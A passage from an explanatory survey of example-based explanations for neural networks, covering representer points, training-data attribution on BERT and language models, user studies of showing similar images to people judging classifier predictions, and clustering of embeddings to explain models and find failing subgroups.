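The condition has two parts. The training objective must include a penalty on large weights in the last layer, equal to a constant λ times the sum of their squares. Training must also have continued until small changes to these weights no longer affect the objective, so that its slope is zero. For class j, the slope consists of the average of the terms rᵢⱼhᵢ from the derivation above and 2λwⱼ from the penalty:

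(1/n)(r₁ⱼh₁ + … + rₙⱼhₙ) + 2λwⱼ = 0

Solving this for wⱼ and taking the dot product with h gives the sum above, with

αᵢⱼ = −rᵢⱼ / (2λn)

Suppose 2λn is 0.1 and there are three training examples, two cats and a dog. Their errors for the class cat are −0.2 and −0.1 for the cats and 0.15 for the dog, so their weights are 2, 1 and −1.5. If their dot products with a new photograph are 3, 1 and 2, the cat score is 6 + 1 − 3 = 4. The dog lowers the score because it resembles the photograph and has a different label.

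Yeh and colleagues call examples that raise a score excitatory and those that lower it inhibitory. Inhibitory examples can reveal problems that a list of similar images from the predicted class would miss. For example, one of their networks labelled an antelope as a deer, and the strongest inhibitory examples showed that many training pictures of an antelope with another animal were labelled as the other animal.

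Networks often don't meet the condition, because they were trained without the penalty or because training stopped too early. Retraining the whole network with the penalty could change its behaviour, so Yeh and colleagues refit only the last layer, with the penalty, to reproduce the original network's outputs. For VGG-16, an image classifier, this took less than a minute on CIFAR-10, and the probabilities calculated from the sum correlated almost perfectly with the network's own.

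The sum is exact, but its terms don't give the effect of removing a training example. Without the dog, training would have produced different errors for the cats and different embeddings for every image, so the cat score wouldn't simply rise by 3. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that representer points are also limited to the final layer's embeddings, while influence functions can take in the whole network. If there are more training examples than entries in the embedding, many other sets of weights would give the same score.

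The weights are still useful for finding wrong labels. Yeh and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a set of car and horse photographs, then simulated a person who checks and corrects the examples with the largest weights first. Checking in this order found about as many wrong labels as influence functions did, and retraining on the corrected data gave higher accuracy. Examples that the model fits well have errors close to zero and therefore small weights. The largest weights belong to examples it fits badly, which often have the wrong label.

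### The best measure for text depends on the purpose

Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared the same families of measures on BERT. For 100 test examples and 500 training examples, rankings by embedding similarity correlated only modestly with rankings by gradients. Influence functions ranked examples much as the gradient dot product did, and relative influence ranked them much as gradient cosine did. This suggests that H, the part of the calculation that takes the most computation, has little effect on the rankings.

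Two of their tests give quite different results. One measures how much the probability of the predicted class falls when the 500 highest-ranked training examples are removed. The other takes HANS pairs that BERT wrongly labelled as entailments and measures the average word overlap within the ten training pairs ranked highest for each. In both tests, they computed gradients for the last layer only.

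| Measure | Fall in probability, film reviews | Fall in probability, MNLI | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.40 |
| Embedding cosine | 0.430 | 0.306 | 0.56 |
| Embedding dot product | 0.513 | 0.273 | 0.44 |
| Influence function | 0.526 | 0.407 | 0.44 |
| Representer points | 0.490 | 0.230 | 0.35 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.516 | 0.446 | 0.44 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.528 | 0.279 | 0.56 |

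On MNLI, removing the examples chosen by the gradient dot product or by influence functions had the largest effect, but these measures were hardly better than random choice at revealing the word overlap. The two cosine measures revealed it best. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that influence functions ranked the same high-loss training examples at the top for many different inputs. Removing 500 such examples may well affect a model a lot, but a list that barely changes between inputs can't explain what is particular to each one.

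The factorisation above explains why the two cosines have the same word overlap. In that test, the model had only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so the cosine of the errors was either 1 or −1. Gradient cosine therefore ranks training pairs that share the predicted label in the same order as embedding cosine does. Film reviews also had two labels, so the gap between 0.430 and 0.528 must come from how the measures rank reviews with the other label, or from chance variation in retraining.

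The measures take very different amounts of time to compute. On a graphics processor from 2015, influence functions took about five minutes per test example for BERT's top five layers and under a hundredth of a second for the last layer alone. Embedding similarity took under a ten-thousandth of a second. For all 1,821 film reviews in the test set, influence functions for the top five layers would take about six days, and embedding similarity would take under a fifth of a second.

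### Results on large language models

Recent studies of large language models disagree about embeddings, largely because they measure success differently. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, judge each measure by how useful it is for a practical task. In one task, they hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples, such as harmful answers, among 10,000 ordinary conversations and fine-tuned a model on the mixture. Each measure was given similar unsafe examples and had to rank the hidden ones at the top. A score of 1 means all the hidden examples came first, while a random order would score below 0.01. In a harder version, the ordinary data also included refusals of harmful requests.

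In another task, each measure had to find the training examples that supported a fact the model had learned. Earlier benchmarks made this easy, because the supporting text usually shared words with the statement of the fact. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the supporting text with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that matching words was no longer enough. The score is the share of supporting examples in the top 50.

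| Task and measure | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe examples, embedding cosine | 0.672 | 0.759 | 0.989 |
| Unsafe examples, gradient cosine | 0.584 | 0.686 | 0.567 |
| Unsafe examples among refusals, embedding cosine | 0.498 | 0.597 | 0.585 |
| Unsafe examples among refusals, gradient cosine | 0.466 | 0.510 | 0.442 |
| Supporting facts, embedding cosine | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 |
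| Supporting facts, gradient cosine | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 |

The embeddings, taken from the language models' own hidden layers, were better than gradient cosine at finding unsafe examples with all three models. With the 8-billion-parameter model, they had an almost perfect score of 0.989, but it dropped to 0.585 when refusals were added to the mixture. A refusal concerns the same harmful subject as an unsafe answer, so the search had evidently relied more on the subject or style of the conversation than on whether the answer was safe. The score for WildGuard, a classifier built to detect harmful text, dropped only from 0.827 to 0.817.

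For tracing facts, gradients did better with the two smaller models but not with the largest one. Jiao and colleagues also confirm that it is important to remove the effect of vector length. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gradient dot product found 22.6% of the supporting examples, while gradient cosine found 62.6%.

Neither measure helped much with choosing data for fine-tuning. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 61.2% of MMLU, a collection of exam questions, after training on examples selected by embedding cosine. It scored 58.4% with examples selected by gradient cosine, and between 59.4% and 60.9% with three random selections.

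A high score on these tasks doesn't show that the retrieved examples influenced the model. Recognising that two conversations are both harmful is similar to passing the identical class test. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, tested influence more directly. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on different subsets of the training data and recorded its loss on each test example. They then checked how well each measure's scores predicted which subsets led to a lower loss. They reported this as a rank correlation multiplied by 100, so 100 would be a perfect prediction and 0 no better than chance.

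Similarity between the model's last-layer embeddings scored an average of 3.86 over four datasets. A general-purpose text embedding model scored 7.65, and even TF-IDF, which compares texts by the words they share, scored 9.98. The gradient methods scored between 11.33 and 18.45, although they rest on assumptions about the loss that Sun and colleagues acknowledge don't hold for modern networks.

SafeRLHF, a dataset with both safe and unsafe responses, is an exception that may help reconcile the two studies. On this dataset, the text embedding model scored 26.80 and the best gradient method scored 26.82. On the other three datasets, the embedding model scored below 2, while the same gradient method scored between 12 and 20. Embeddings may predict influence well when the training data fall into distinct kinds with opposite effects, and poorly when the differences are subtler.

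Sun and colleagues also show that the weakness comes from what the embeddings were trained for. Their method, AirRep, starts from the same text embedding model and trains it further on the results of 10,000 fine-tuning runs, each on a subset of 1,000 examples, so that it gives higher scores to subsets that lead to a lower loss. When combining the scores of a subset's examples, it also gives more weight to those most similar to the input. AirRep scored 26.23 on average, and once trained it is about 80 times more efficient to run than the gradient methods.

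However, AirRep's embeddings come from a separate model. Two examples that are close together in its embedding space have similar effects on training, but the language model may represent them quite differently. AirRep therefore can't show how the language model processes an input, which is what people usually want to learn when they compare the language model's own embeddings.

Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods and found an even weaker relation between gradient and embedding rankings than Pezeshkpour and colleagues had found for BERT. The pattern was similar across all seven models they tested, so it probably isn't specific to one architecture.

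Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two random training documents another method would rank higher. Within a family of methods, such as those based on gradients, accuracy was often above 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. Between gradient and embedding methods, it was at most 65%. Some pairs of gradient methods had high accuracy on this test even though their rankings had almost no correlation on average. The researchers conclude that a low correlation needn't prevent one method from replacing another.

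This conclusion is doubtful because it relies on a separate predictor fitted to each test example. Each predictor has a single adjustable weight, so it can do little more than keep one method's ordering of the documents or reverse it to predict the other's. High accuracy with no average correlation probably means that the two methods' rankings agree for some inputs and are reversed for others. Anyone using one method in place of the other would need to know which case applies to each input, and finding out requires running the method they hoped to avoid.

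## Whether similar examples help people judge a prediction

Hanawa and colleagues' class tests are based on the assumption that people find an explanation convincing if the example comes from the predicted class. But a convincing explanation is only helpful if the prediction is right. User studies can check whether similar examples help people judge a prediction by showing them the prediction with or without the examples and asking whether they accept it.

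These studies measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Trust is how much people say, usually in a questionnaire, that they rely on or believe in the system. Agreement is the share of predictions they accept. A correct decision means accepting a right prediction or rejecting a wrong one. Suppose a classifier labels seven of ten photographs correctly. Someone who accepts all ten labels has 100% agreement, but only 70% of their decisions are correct. Someone who accepts six of the right labels and one of the wrong ones has 70% agreement, and 80% of their decisions are correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure such decisions, also lists over-reliance (accepting wrong predictions) and under-reliance (rejecting right ones).

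### Nearest photographs compared with heatmaps

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared nearest training images with heatmaps, which highlight the parts of a photograph that mattered for the prediction. They recruited 320 people online. Of these, 161 judged photographs from ImageNet and 159 judged photographs from Stanford Dogs, a subset of ImageNet with 120 breeds. Each person saw 30 photographs with a ResNet's label and its softmax confidence, and decided whether each label was right. There were five conditions, each with 30 to 35 people per dataset:

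- **Confidence only:** no further explanation.
- **GradCAM:** a heatmap calculated from gradients.
- **Extremal perturbation:** a heatmap of the small areas that best preserve the score of the predicted class.
- **Salient object:** a heatmap of the most prominent object, from a separate network that knows nothing about the classifier.
- **Nearest images:** the three training images of the predicted class whose embeddings at the last convolutional layer had the smallest Euclidean distance to that of the photograph.

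For each dataset, the researchers chose 150 correctly labelled photographs, 150 incorrectly labelled ones and 150 that they had altered slightly to cause an incorrect label. The table shows the average share of correct decisions.

| Condition | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
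| Nearest images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the group shown nearest images did best. It beat the GradCAM and salient-object groups by a statistically significant margin, but the paper doesn't report a significant advantage over the group shown confidence alone. On dogs, people shown nearest images did significantly worse than people shown confidence alone. About two thirds of the labels were wrong, so anyone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any of the dog groups did.

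Neighbours can help people spot a wrong label. The classifier had labelled a photograph of a bee eater as a lorikeet, but the nearest lorikeets had a distinctive blue and orange pattern that the bee eater lacked. If even the most similar lorikeets look different from the bird, the label is probably wrong. This works less well for dogs, because the nearest images of the wrong breed can look almost identical to the dog, at least to people who don't know the breeds.

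Before each question, everyone, including the confidence-only group, saw a short definition of the predicted class and three random training images from it. The experiment therefore measured how much the nearest images help beyond random ones. The benefit of seeing any examples rather than none could be larger.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine learning researchers. The six who saw nearest images decided correctly 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the five who saw GradCAM heatmaps. These groups are very small, and no experts saw the model's confidence alone.

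### The benefit depends on how often the classifier is right

The averages combine two kinds of decision that neighbours can affect in opposite ways. For the unaltered photographs, the results were:

| Condition | ImageNet, right labels accepted | ImageNet, wrong labels rejected | Dogs, right labels accepted | Dogs, wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 85.6% | 60.8% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
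| Nearest images | 89.3% | 63.3% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

On ImageNet, seeing the neighbours improved people's accuracy on both right and wrong labels. On dogs, it made people more likely to accept a label whether or not it was right, and they accepted 73.4% of labels overall, up from 66.7%. Their accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points on right labels and fell by 8.7 on wrong ones. If these rates stay the same, showing the neighbours raises the share of correct decisions only when the classifier is right more than about two thirds of the time.

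Only half of the unaltered photographs in the test were labelled correctly, but the classifier does much better on dogs in general. When the researchers reweighted the results to match the usual mix of dog photographs, people who saw the nearest images decided correctly 82.9% of the time. A rule that accepts every label with a confidence of at least 0.5 is correct 81.1% of the time, and all the other groups did worse than it. The order reversed because in about 71% of dog photographs the label is right and the classifier is highly confident. People accepted 97.5% of these labels when they saw the nearest images and 86.7% when they saw only the confidence.

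So seeing the neighbours made people worse at judging predictions in the test, but would probably make them better at it in everyday use. The test result is the relevant one for someone whose job is to find mistakes. The estimate for everyday use assumes that people would behave the same way if mistakes were rarer, but they might well become less suspicious.

### Neighbours that decide the label

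*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) tested classifiers that use similar images to choose the label, unlike the classifier in the 2021 experiment. The simplest took a vote among the 20 nearest training images by cosine similarity. People saw up to five of these images from the winning class.

They also tested two classifiers that compare parts of photographs, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr. Both start with the 50 nearest images and divide each photograph into 49 patches. Both then re-rank the images by the similarity of the five best-matching pairs of patches and predict the most common class among the top 20. EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr differ in how they pair the patches. The explanation shows images from the predicted class with boxes around the matching patches, such as the heads of two birds.

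About 60 people per condition judged photographs from ImageNet or from CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species. Half the labels were right. In another condition, people saw the images that CHM-Corr chose, but without the boxes.

| What people saw | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, birds |
|---|---|---|
| A ResNet's label, no explanation | 81.6% | 65.5% |
| Nearest images from the vote | 75.8% | 64.8% |
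| EMD-Corr images with boxes | 78.9% | 67.6% |
| CHM-Corr images with boxes | 77.2% | 69.7% |
| CHM-Corr images without boxes | 77.6% | 65.7% |

On ImageNet, people did best without any explanation, which seems to contradict the 2021 result. However, each classifier made different mistakes, so the groups judged different images and labels. The difference between the first two rows could therefore come from one classifier's mistakes being easier to spot. On birds, people who saw the nearest images rejected 33.2% of wrong labels, while people who saw no explanation rejected 41.2%, but this result is only suggestive for the same reason.

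Comparing people who saw boxes with people who didn't is a cleaner test, because the same classifier produced the images and labels for both groups. On birds, people who saw the boxes rejected 53.5% of wrong labels. The overall results imply that those who didn't see them rejected only about 39%. But people who saw the boxes also accepted fewer right labels, 86% compared with about 93%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that some boxes marked uninformative background, which made people doubt the classifier. If so, the boxes helped by showing a weakness in how the classifier compared images that people couldn't see from whole images. On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference.

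As with NN-kNN, the images people see can leave out part of the vote. Suppose 12 of the 20 neighbours vote for one species and eight for another. People see five of the 12 and a confidence of 60%, but none of the eight photographs of the other species.

### Two terns that look alike

The main risk of showing neighbours from the predicted class is that they make a wrong prediction look well supported. In the bird study, 13 of the people who saw nearest images did not reject the label "Caspian tern" for a photograph of an elegant tern. Both species are pale seabirds with a black cap and a reddish or orange bill. The Caspian tern's bill is much thicker, but someone who has never compared the two may not know to look at it.

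A calculation with invented numbers shows how little the Caspian terns alone can tell such a person. Suppose the bird must be one of these two species and the person initially thinks there is an 80% chance that the label "Caspian tern" is right. The search finds convincing Caspian terns for 95% of photographs of Caspian terns, and also for 85% of photographs of elegant terns. After seeing convincing neighbours, the person should put the chance that the label is right at

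(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.85) ≈ 0.82

The neighbours have raised the chance by only two percentage points, because they would probably have looked convincing even if the label were wrong.

Now suppose the person also sees the nearest elegant terns and can compare the bills. For 80% of elegant terns, but only 10% of Caspian terns, the bill looks more like those of the elegant terns. If it does so here, the chance that the label is right falls from 0.82 to

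(0.82 × 0.10) / (0.82 × 0.10 + 0.18 × 0.80) ≈ 0.36

If the bill looks more like those of the Caspian terns, the chance rises to about 0.95. Neighbours from the runner-up class therefore let the person tell which visible differences matter, and can count for or against the label. They help little if the person can't see the differences between the species in the photograph.

### Showing neighbours from several probable classes

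*PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on the same bird dataset. One group of 33 people saw the five nearest images from the predicted species. Another group of 27 saw the nearest image from each of the five species to which the classifier gave the highest probabilities. Each person judged 30 photographs, and about half the labels were wrong.

| Outcome | Predicted species only | Five probable species |
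|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 22.3% | 49.3% |
| All correct decisions | 54.6% | 64.6% |

People who saw example images of only the predicted species did little better than chance, because they accepted about 85% of all labels. The other group caught more than twice as many wrong labels but also rejected more correct ones. The participants were volunteers from the researchers' institution. Both groups saw examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether either set of images was better than none.

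The correct species is usually among the alternatives. The ResNet used to build this classifier ranked the correct species first for 85.9% of photographs and in the top five for 97.5%. When the ResNet was wrong, the correct species was therefore among the next four about 82% of the time. It was second in about half of the mistakes, so even a single alternative would help in many cases.

Again, whether people should see these alternatives depends on how often the classifier is wrong. Compared with showing neighbours from the predicted species alone, showing the alternatives raised people's accuracy on wrong labels by 27.0 percentage points and lowered it on right labels by 11.2. At these rates, the alternatives help overall only if more than about 29% of labels are wrong. The classifier was wrong for 11.4% of the bird photographs. At that error rate, people who saw five species would decide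 correctly about 76% of the time, compared with 83% for those who saw one and 89% for somebody who accepted every label.

The alternatives may still be useful, for example if a system shows them only when the classifier is uncertain and mistakes are more common, or when accepting a wrong label would do much more harm than checking a right one. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations could lower people's confidence enough to harm their decisions, especially when they have little time.

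The researchers also tested whether a computer could make the comparison. For each photograph, they took the nearest training image from each of the ten most probable species and chose the species whose image had the highest cosine similarity to the photograph. This was right only 60.2% of the time. A second network, trained to judge whether two photographs show the same species, raised this to 87.7%. Multiplying its scores by the classifier's probabilities gave 88.6%, compared with 85.8% for the classifier alone. The neighbours evidently contain useful information about the alternative species, but distance in the classifier's embedding space is a poor way to extract it.

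### Typical examples instead of the nearest ones

Neighbours from the predicted class may mislead people because they are so close to the input. The search picks the class members that look most like the input, and for a misclassified image these may be unusual members of the class. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, instead showed people typical members of the predicted class.

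They used handwritten digits in Kannada, a script from southern India that the participants were unlikely to know. To find typical examples of a digit, the method takes the following steps:

1. Estimate which areas of the image matter most for recognising the digit.
2. Create an average-looking image by taking the median value of each pixel over all training images of the digit.
3. Choose the three training images that differ least from this median image in the important areas.

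The chosen examples were farther from the input than ordinary nearest neighbours, with an average Euclidean distance of 6.87 compared with 4.92. The formula for the final step uses nothing about the input except its predicted class, so every image that the classifier labels as a 4 gets the same three examples unless an earlier search narrows the candidates.

The study had 98 participants. One group saw the typical examples and the other saw nearest neighbours, which the researchers found by weighting each entry of the embedding by its importance for the predicted class. Both groups judged 36 images, half of them misclassified, and rated how correct each classification seemed on a scale from 1 to 5, with 5 the most correct. Misclassified digits got an average rating of 2.49 with typical examples and 2.83 with nearest neighbours, while correctly classified digits got 4.33 and 4.35. People judged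 correctly 70% of the time with typical examples and 65% with nearest neighbours, and they took 12.9 seconds per image instead of 15.7.

Typical examples therefore helped people notice mistakes without making them doubt correct labels, a better result than the trade-off in the bird studies. If an input is wrongly labelled as a 4, an ordinary 4 makes the difference easier to see than a badly written 4 that resembles the input. The advantage might be smaller for photographs, because a median image of birds in different poses would be blurry. This study also had no group without examples.

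### Evidence on trust, agreement and correct decisions

Ford and Keane also asked people how much they trusted the system and how satisfied they were with it. Neither rating differed significantly between the groups, although one group made better decisions. People rated the examples as less helpful when the system misclassified the digit, which is when they most needed help. Asking people whether they like an explanation is therefore a poor way to find out whether it improves their decisions.

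How often people agree with a system's predictions is also a poor measure of how well they judge them. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people followed a system's predictions significantly more often with neutral written explanations than with the predictions alone, but the explanations had no significant effect on accuracy. In the dog experiment, similar images raised agreement but lowered the share of correct decisions.

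There is fairly strong evidence that similar examples affect whether people agree with a prediction, although agreement can rise or fall depending on which examples they see. Some evidence suggests that similar examples improve decisions, mainly when people can see for themselves how the input differs from the examples. None of these studies shows that the examples increase trust.

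## Grouping inputs by their embeddings

Nearest neighbours explain one prediction at a time. To see how a network sorts thousands of inputs, researchers cluster the embeddings and look for what the inputs in each cluster have in common. Liu and Arık (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering*, use such clusters to build a simpler model that imitates an image classifier and explains its predictions.

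### A stand-in model built from clusters

The method leaves the original network's weights unchanged and builds the stand-in as follows:

1. Choose several layers at different depths. For a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10, Liu and Arık chose four.
2. At each of these layers, train an autoencoder on the embeddings of the training images. Its encoder compresses an embedding to a short list of numbers, here 20, and its decoder tries to restore the original from that list.
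3. Set the number of clusters, here 15 per layer. Then adjust the cluster centres and the encoder together, so that the compressed embeddings gather around the centres.
4. For each cluster, record the share of its training images that belongs to each class.
5. For a new image, convert its distances to the centres into a probability of belonging to each cluster.
6. Multiply these probabilities by the class shares, add up the products for each class, and average the results over the layers.

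For one layer, the probability of class y for image x is

p(y | x) = p(y | cluster 1) × p(cluster 1 | x) + … + p(y | cluster 15) × p(cluster 15 | x)

Suppose a photograph belongs to cluster A with probability 0.9 and to cluster B with probability 0.1. Horses make up 80% of the training images in A and 30% of those in B, and the rest are deer. This layer gives horse a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. If an earlier layer gives horse only 0.45, the average of the two layers is 0.60 and the stand-in predicts horse.

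The explanation consists of the clusters the photograph falls into and the training images closest to their centres. At the first chosen layer, images in the same cluster mostly shared colours and shapes. One cluster contained a cat and a frog with similar outlines and greyish-green colours. At the last chosen layer, some clusters were narrower than the class labels. For example, one showed only whole horses facing the same way, although the horse class also includes pictures of heads.

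### How closely the stand-in matches the network

Liu and Arık measured fidelity, the share of test images for which the stand-in predicts the same class as the network. For CIFAR-100, they trained the network on 20 broad classes instead of the usual 100.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of the stand-in | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.9% | 84.5% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-100, broad classes | 59% | 51% | 61% |

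Two accurate classifiers agree on most images because both are right, so the network's mistakes are more informative. On CIFAR-10, both models can be right for at most 84.5% of the images. Given how often they agree, they must have given the same wrong label to at least 7.8%. The network was wrong for 13.1%, so the stand-in repeated at least 60% of its mistakes. On CIFAR-100, the same calculation gives a minimum of only about a quarter. For 39% of CIFAR-100 images, the clusters explain a prediction that the network didn't make.

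Weighting the layers equally doesn't give them equal influence. Clusters in the early layers mix the classes, so their class shares are fairly even and rarely change which class scores highest. The paper doesn't report fidelity for each layer separately, and the last chosen layer may account for nearly all of the fidelity. Someone who sees that a photograph fell into an early-layer cluster of greyish-green images could easily overestimate how much that affected the result.

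Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, assess clustering by standards from the philosophy of science. They consider it falsifiable, because anyone can test how well the clusters predict the network's behaviour, and they note that the number of clusters controls how simple the explanation is. They mainly object that clusters don't trace the causal steps from input to output. Fidelity also has to be weighed against simplicity, because with one cluster per training image, the stand-in would be close to a nearest-neighbour classifier and would no longer summarise anything.

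### What people thought of the similar images

The compressed embeddings can also be used to find similar training images. Liu and Arık tested this on CIFAR-100 with 18 people in 316 trials. In each trial, a person saw a test image and 12 training images, three from each of four sources, and picked the training image most similar to the test image. People picked an image found by the clustering method 41% of the time, a random image with the same detailed label as the test image (such as the exact kind of animal) 37% of the time, and one of the ordinary nearest neighbours at the last hidden layer 18% of the time.

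The method differs from the ordinary search by both combining several layers and compressing each embedding, so the study can't separate the effects of the two changes. Early layers respond to colour and shape, so adding them would probably make the results look more similar to a human viewer even without clustering. This similarity makes the results more plausible but doesn't show that they are more faithful.

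In a second study, Liu and Arık trained a network that detected defects in magnetic tiles with 94% accuracy. In 419 trials, 16 people saw a tile, the network's prediction and three training images without labels, and rated their trust in the prediction from 1 to 5.

| Source of the three training images | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Ten most similar images from the predicted class | 3.91 |
| Ten most similar images from any class | 3.67 |
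| Random images from the predicted class | 3.01 |
| Random images with the tile's true defect type | 2.95 |
| Random images from any class | 2.59 |

Similar images clearly led to higher trust than random ones. But nobody rated a prediction without any images, so the random images may have lowered trust instead of the similar ones raising it. The paper also doesn't separate right predictions from wrong ones.

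### Which pixels or words put an input in a cluster

A cluster's typical members don't reveal which of their shared features matter. Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, solve this for k-means by rewriting the choice of cluster as extra network layers. If a is the centre of the input's cluster and b the centre of a rival cluster, the evidence for a over b is the difference between the squared distances:

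‖h − b‖² − ‖h − a‖² = 2(a − b) · h + ‖b‖² − ‖a‖²

The squared length of h cancels, which leaves a weighted sum of its entries plus a constant, like a class score. Suppose a = (3, 1), b = (1, 1) and h = (2.5, 4). The squared distances are 9.25 to a and 11.25 to b, so the evidence for a is 11.25 − 9.25 = 2. The second entry of h contributes 9 to each squared distance, but its weight is zero because the two centres have the same second entry.

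When there are several rivals, the method takes a smoothed minimum of these differences, so the nearest rival counts most. It then works backwards through the network to the pixels, dividing the evidence at each layer among that layer's inputs according to their contributions.

For a handwritten 3, Kauffmann and colleagues' method highlighted two empty areas on the left that would turn the 3 into an 8 if filled in. To test such highlights, they replaced the most relevant pixels first and recorded how quickly the evidence fell. Their method did better than two equally fast alternatives. Two slower methods did better still, but they had an advantage because they used the same reference image as the test.

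The method also works for text. Kauffmann and colleagues averaged the word embeddings of each message from 20 mailing lists and clustered the averages. The clusters matched the lists poorly, with a purity of only 45%. However, in two messages from different lists that shared a cluster, the method highlighted "evidence" in both, along with related words such as "court" and "warrant". Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that clusters with low purity aren't necessarily bad. But a few selected messages can show only that some of a cluster's members belong together, not that most do.

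### Separating the meanings of one neuron

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers usually study a neuron by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, but these texts can be a confusing mixture. In *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, Foote (2024) sorts them by clustering.

Ordinary embeddings contain a lot of information that the neuron ignores. Foote therefore multiplies each entry of the embedding h that reaches the neuron by the neuron's weight for that entry:

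e = (h₁w₁, h₂w₂, …, hₙwₙ)

This list of products is the neuron embedding. The neuron itself adds up the products, which hides where the total came from.

Suppose a neuron has the weights (2, 2, 0) and receives the embeddings (3, 0, 4) and (0, 3, 4) for two words. The weighted sum is 6 for both, so the neuron responds equally to them. The cosine similarity of the two embeddings is 16/25 = 0.64, entirely because of the third entry, which has a weight of 0. Multiplying each entry by its weight gives the neuron embeddings (6, 0, 0) and (0, 6, 0). Their cosine similarity is 0 because the neuron's response comes from the first entry for one word and the second entry for the other.

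Foote ran 10,000 texts through GPT2-small, a 12-layer language model from 2019, and for each neuron collected up to 100 examples that produced at least 75% of the neuron's maximum activation. Foote then put each example in its own cluster and repeatedly merged the closest clusters until all remaining clusters were more than 0.5 apart, with distance defined as 1 minus the cosine similarity. The analyst sets the number of clusters only indirectly, through the 0.5 limit.

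One neuron's examples formed six clusters, two of which concerned numbers of events. Another neuron had two uses, one with almost 50 times as many examples as the other. Someone who read only the top ten examples would probably have missed the rare use.

Across all neurons, the typical distance within a cluster was 0.21 with neuron embeddings and 0.31 with ordinary ones. The distance between clusters was 0.73 with neuron embeddings and 0.63 with ordinary ones. Tighter clusters are easier to separate, but they needn't correspond to distinct meanings. Foote judged the meanings by reading examples. The method also misses weaker responses, as well as meanings that several neurons represent together.

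Foote also tried rewarding tight clusters while training a sparse autoencoder, which represents a layer's output using many more neurons, only a few of which should be active at a time. On a small MNIST network, the average distance between a neuron's examples fell from 0.21 to 0.08, and the share of neurons that never activated fell from 23.8% to 3.7%. But replacing the layer's original output with the autoencoder's reduced accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 1.5 without the reward. Once training rewards short distances, they are no longer independent evidence that each neuron has a single meaning.

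### Subgroups on which a classifier fails

Clusters can also reveal failures that don't show up in overall accuracy. A well-known classifier of chest X-rays was much worse at recognising a collapsed lung in patients without a chest drain, a common treatment for the condition. Patients who haven't yet been treated most need the diagnosis, but hospital records may not list who has a drain.

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, explain why embeddings should differ between such subgroups. The network's final step uses only the embedding, so if two subgroups of a class had the same distribution of embeddings, the network would be equally accurate on both. A difference in accuracy therefore means that the two distributions differ, and a larger difference in accuracy requires a larger difference between the distributions.

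Their method, GEORGE, has five steps:

1. Train a network on the ordinary class labels.
2. Compress its embeddings at the last hidden layer with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together.
3. Cluster the embeddings of each class separately.
4. Measure accuracy in each cluster.
5. Train a new network to reduce the loss on whichever cluster has the highest average loss.

They compared the clusters with known subgroups. In Waterbirds, 95% of land birds appear on land and 95% of water birds on water, so a network can mistake a water bird on land for a land bird. In CelebA, a dataset of faces, only 6% of blond people are men. A third dataset contains pictures of skin lesions, and many of those showing harmless lesions include a coloured patch that makes them easy to classify. In the table, precision is the share of the best-matching cluster that belongs to the subgroup, and recall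 is the share of the subgroup that the cluster contains.

| Subgroup | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Blond men | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Harmless lesions without a patch | 48% | 0.99 | 0.59 |

The clusters contained most of the water birds on land and most of the blond men, but more than four fifths of their members belonged to other subgroups. Anyone who looked at a few members of a cluster would probably have misjudged what it represented.

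Imprecise clusters can still improve training. Using them raised accuracy on the worst subgroup from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA. Using the true subgroup labels instead raised it to 89.3% on CelebA. The paper's headline gain of up to 22 points comes from a version of Waterbirds that gave rare subgroups more weight in the choice of the final network. Training with clusters brought no real improvement on skin lesions.

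Accuracy on the worst cluster also tends to be higher than accuracy on the worst subgroup. The original CelebA network was 95.7% accurate overall, 56.7% accurate on its worst cluster and 40.3% accurate on its worst subgroup, so an analyst using the clusters would have noticed the problem but underestimated it.

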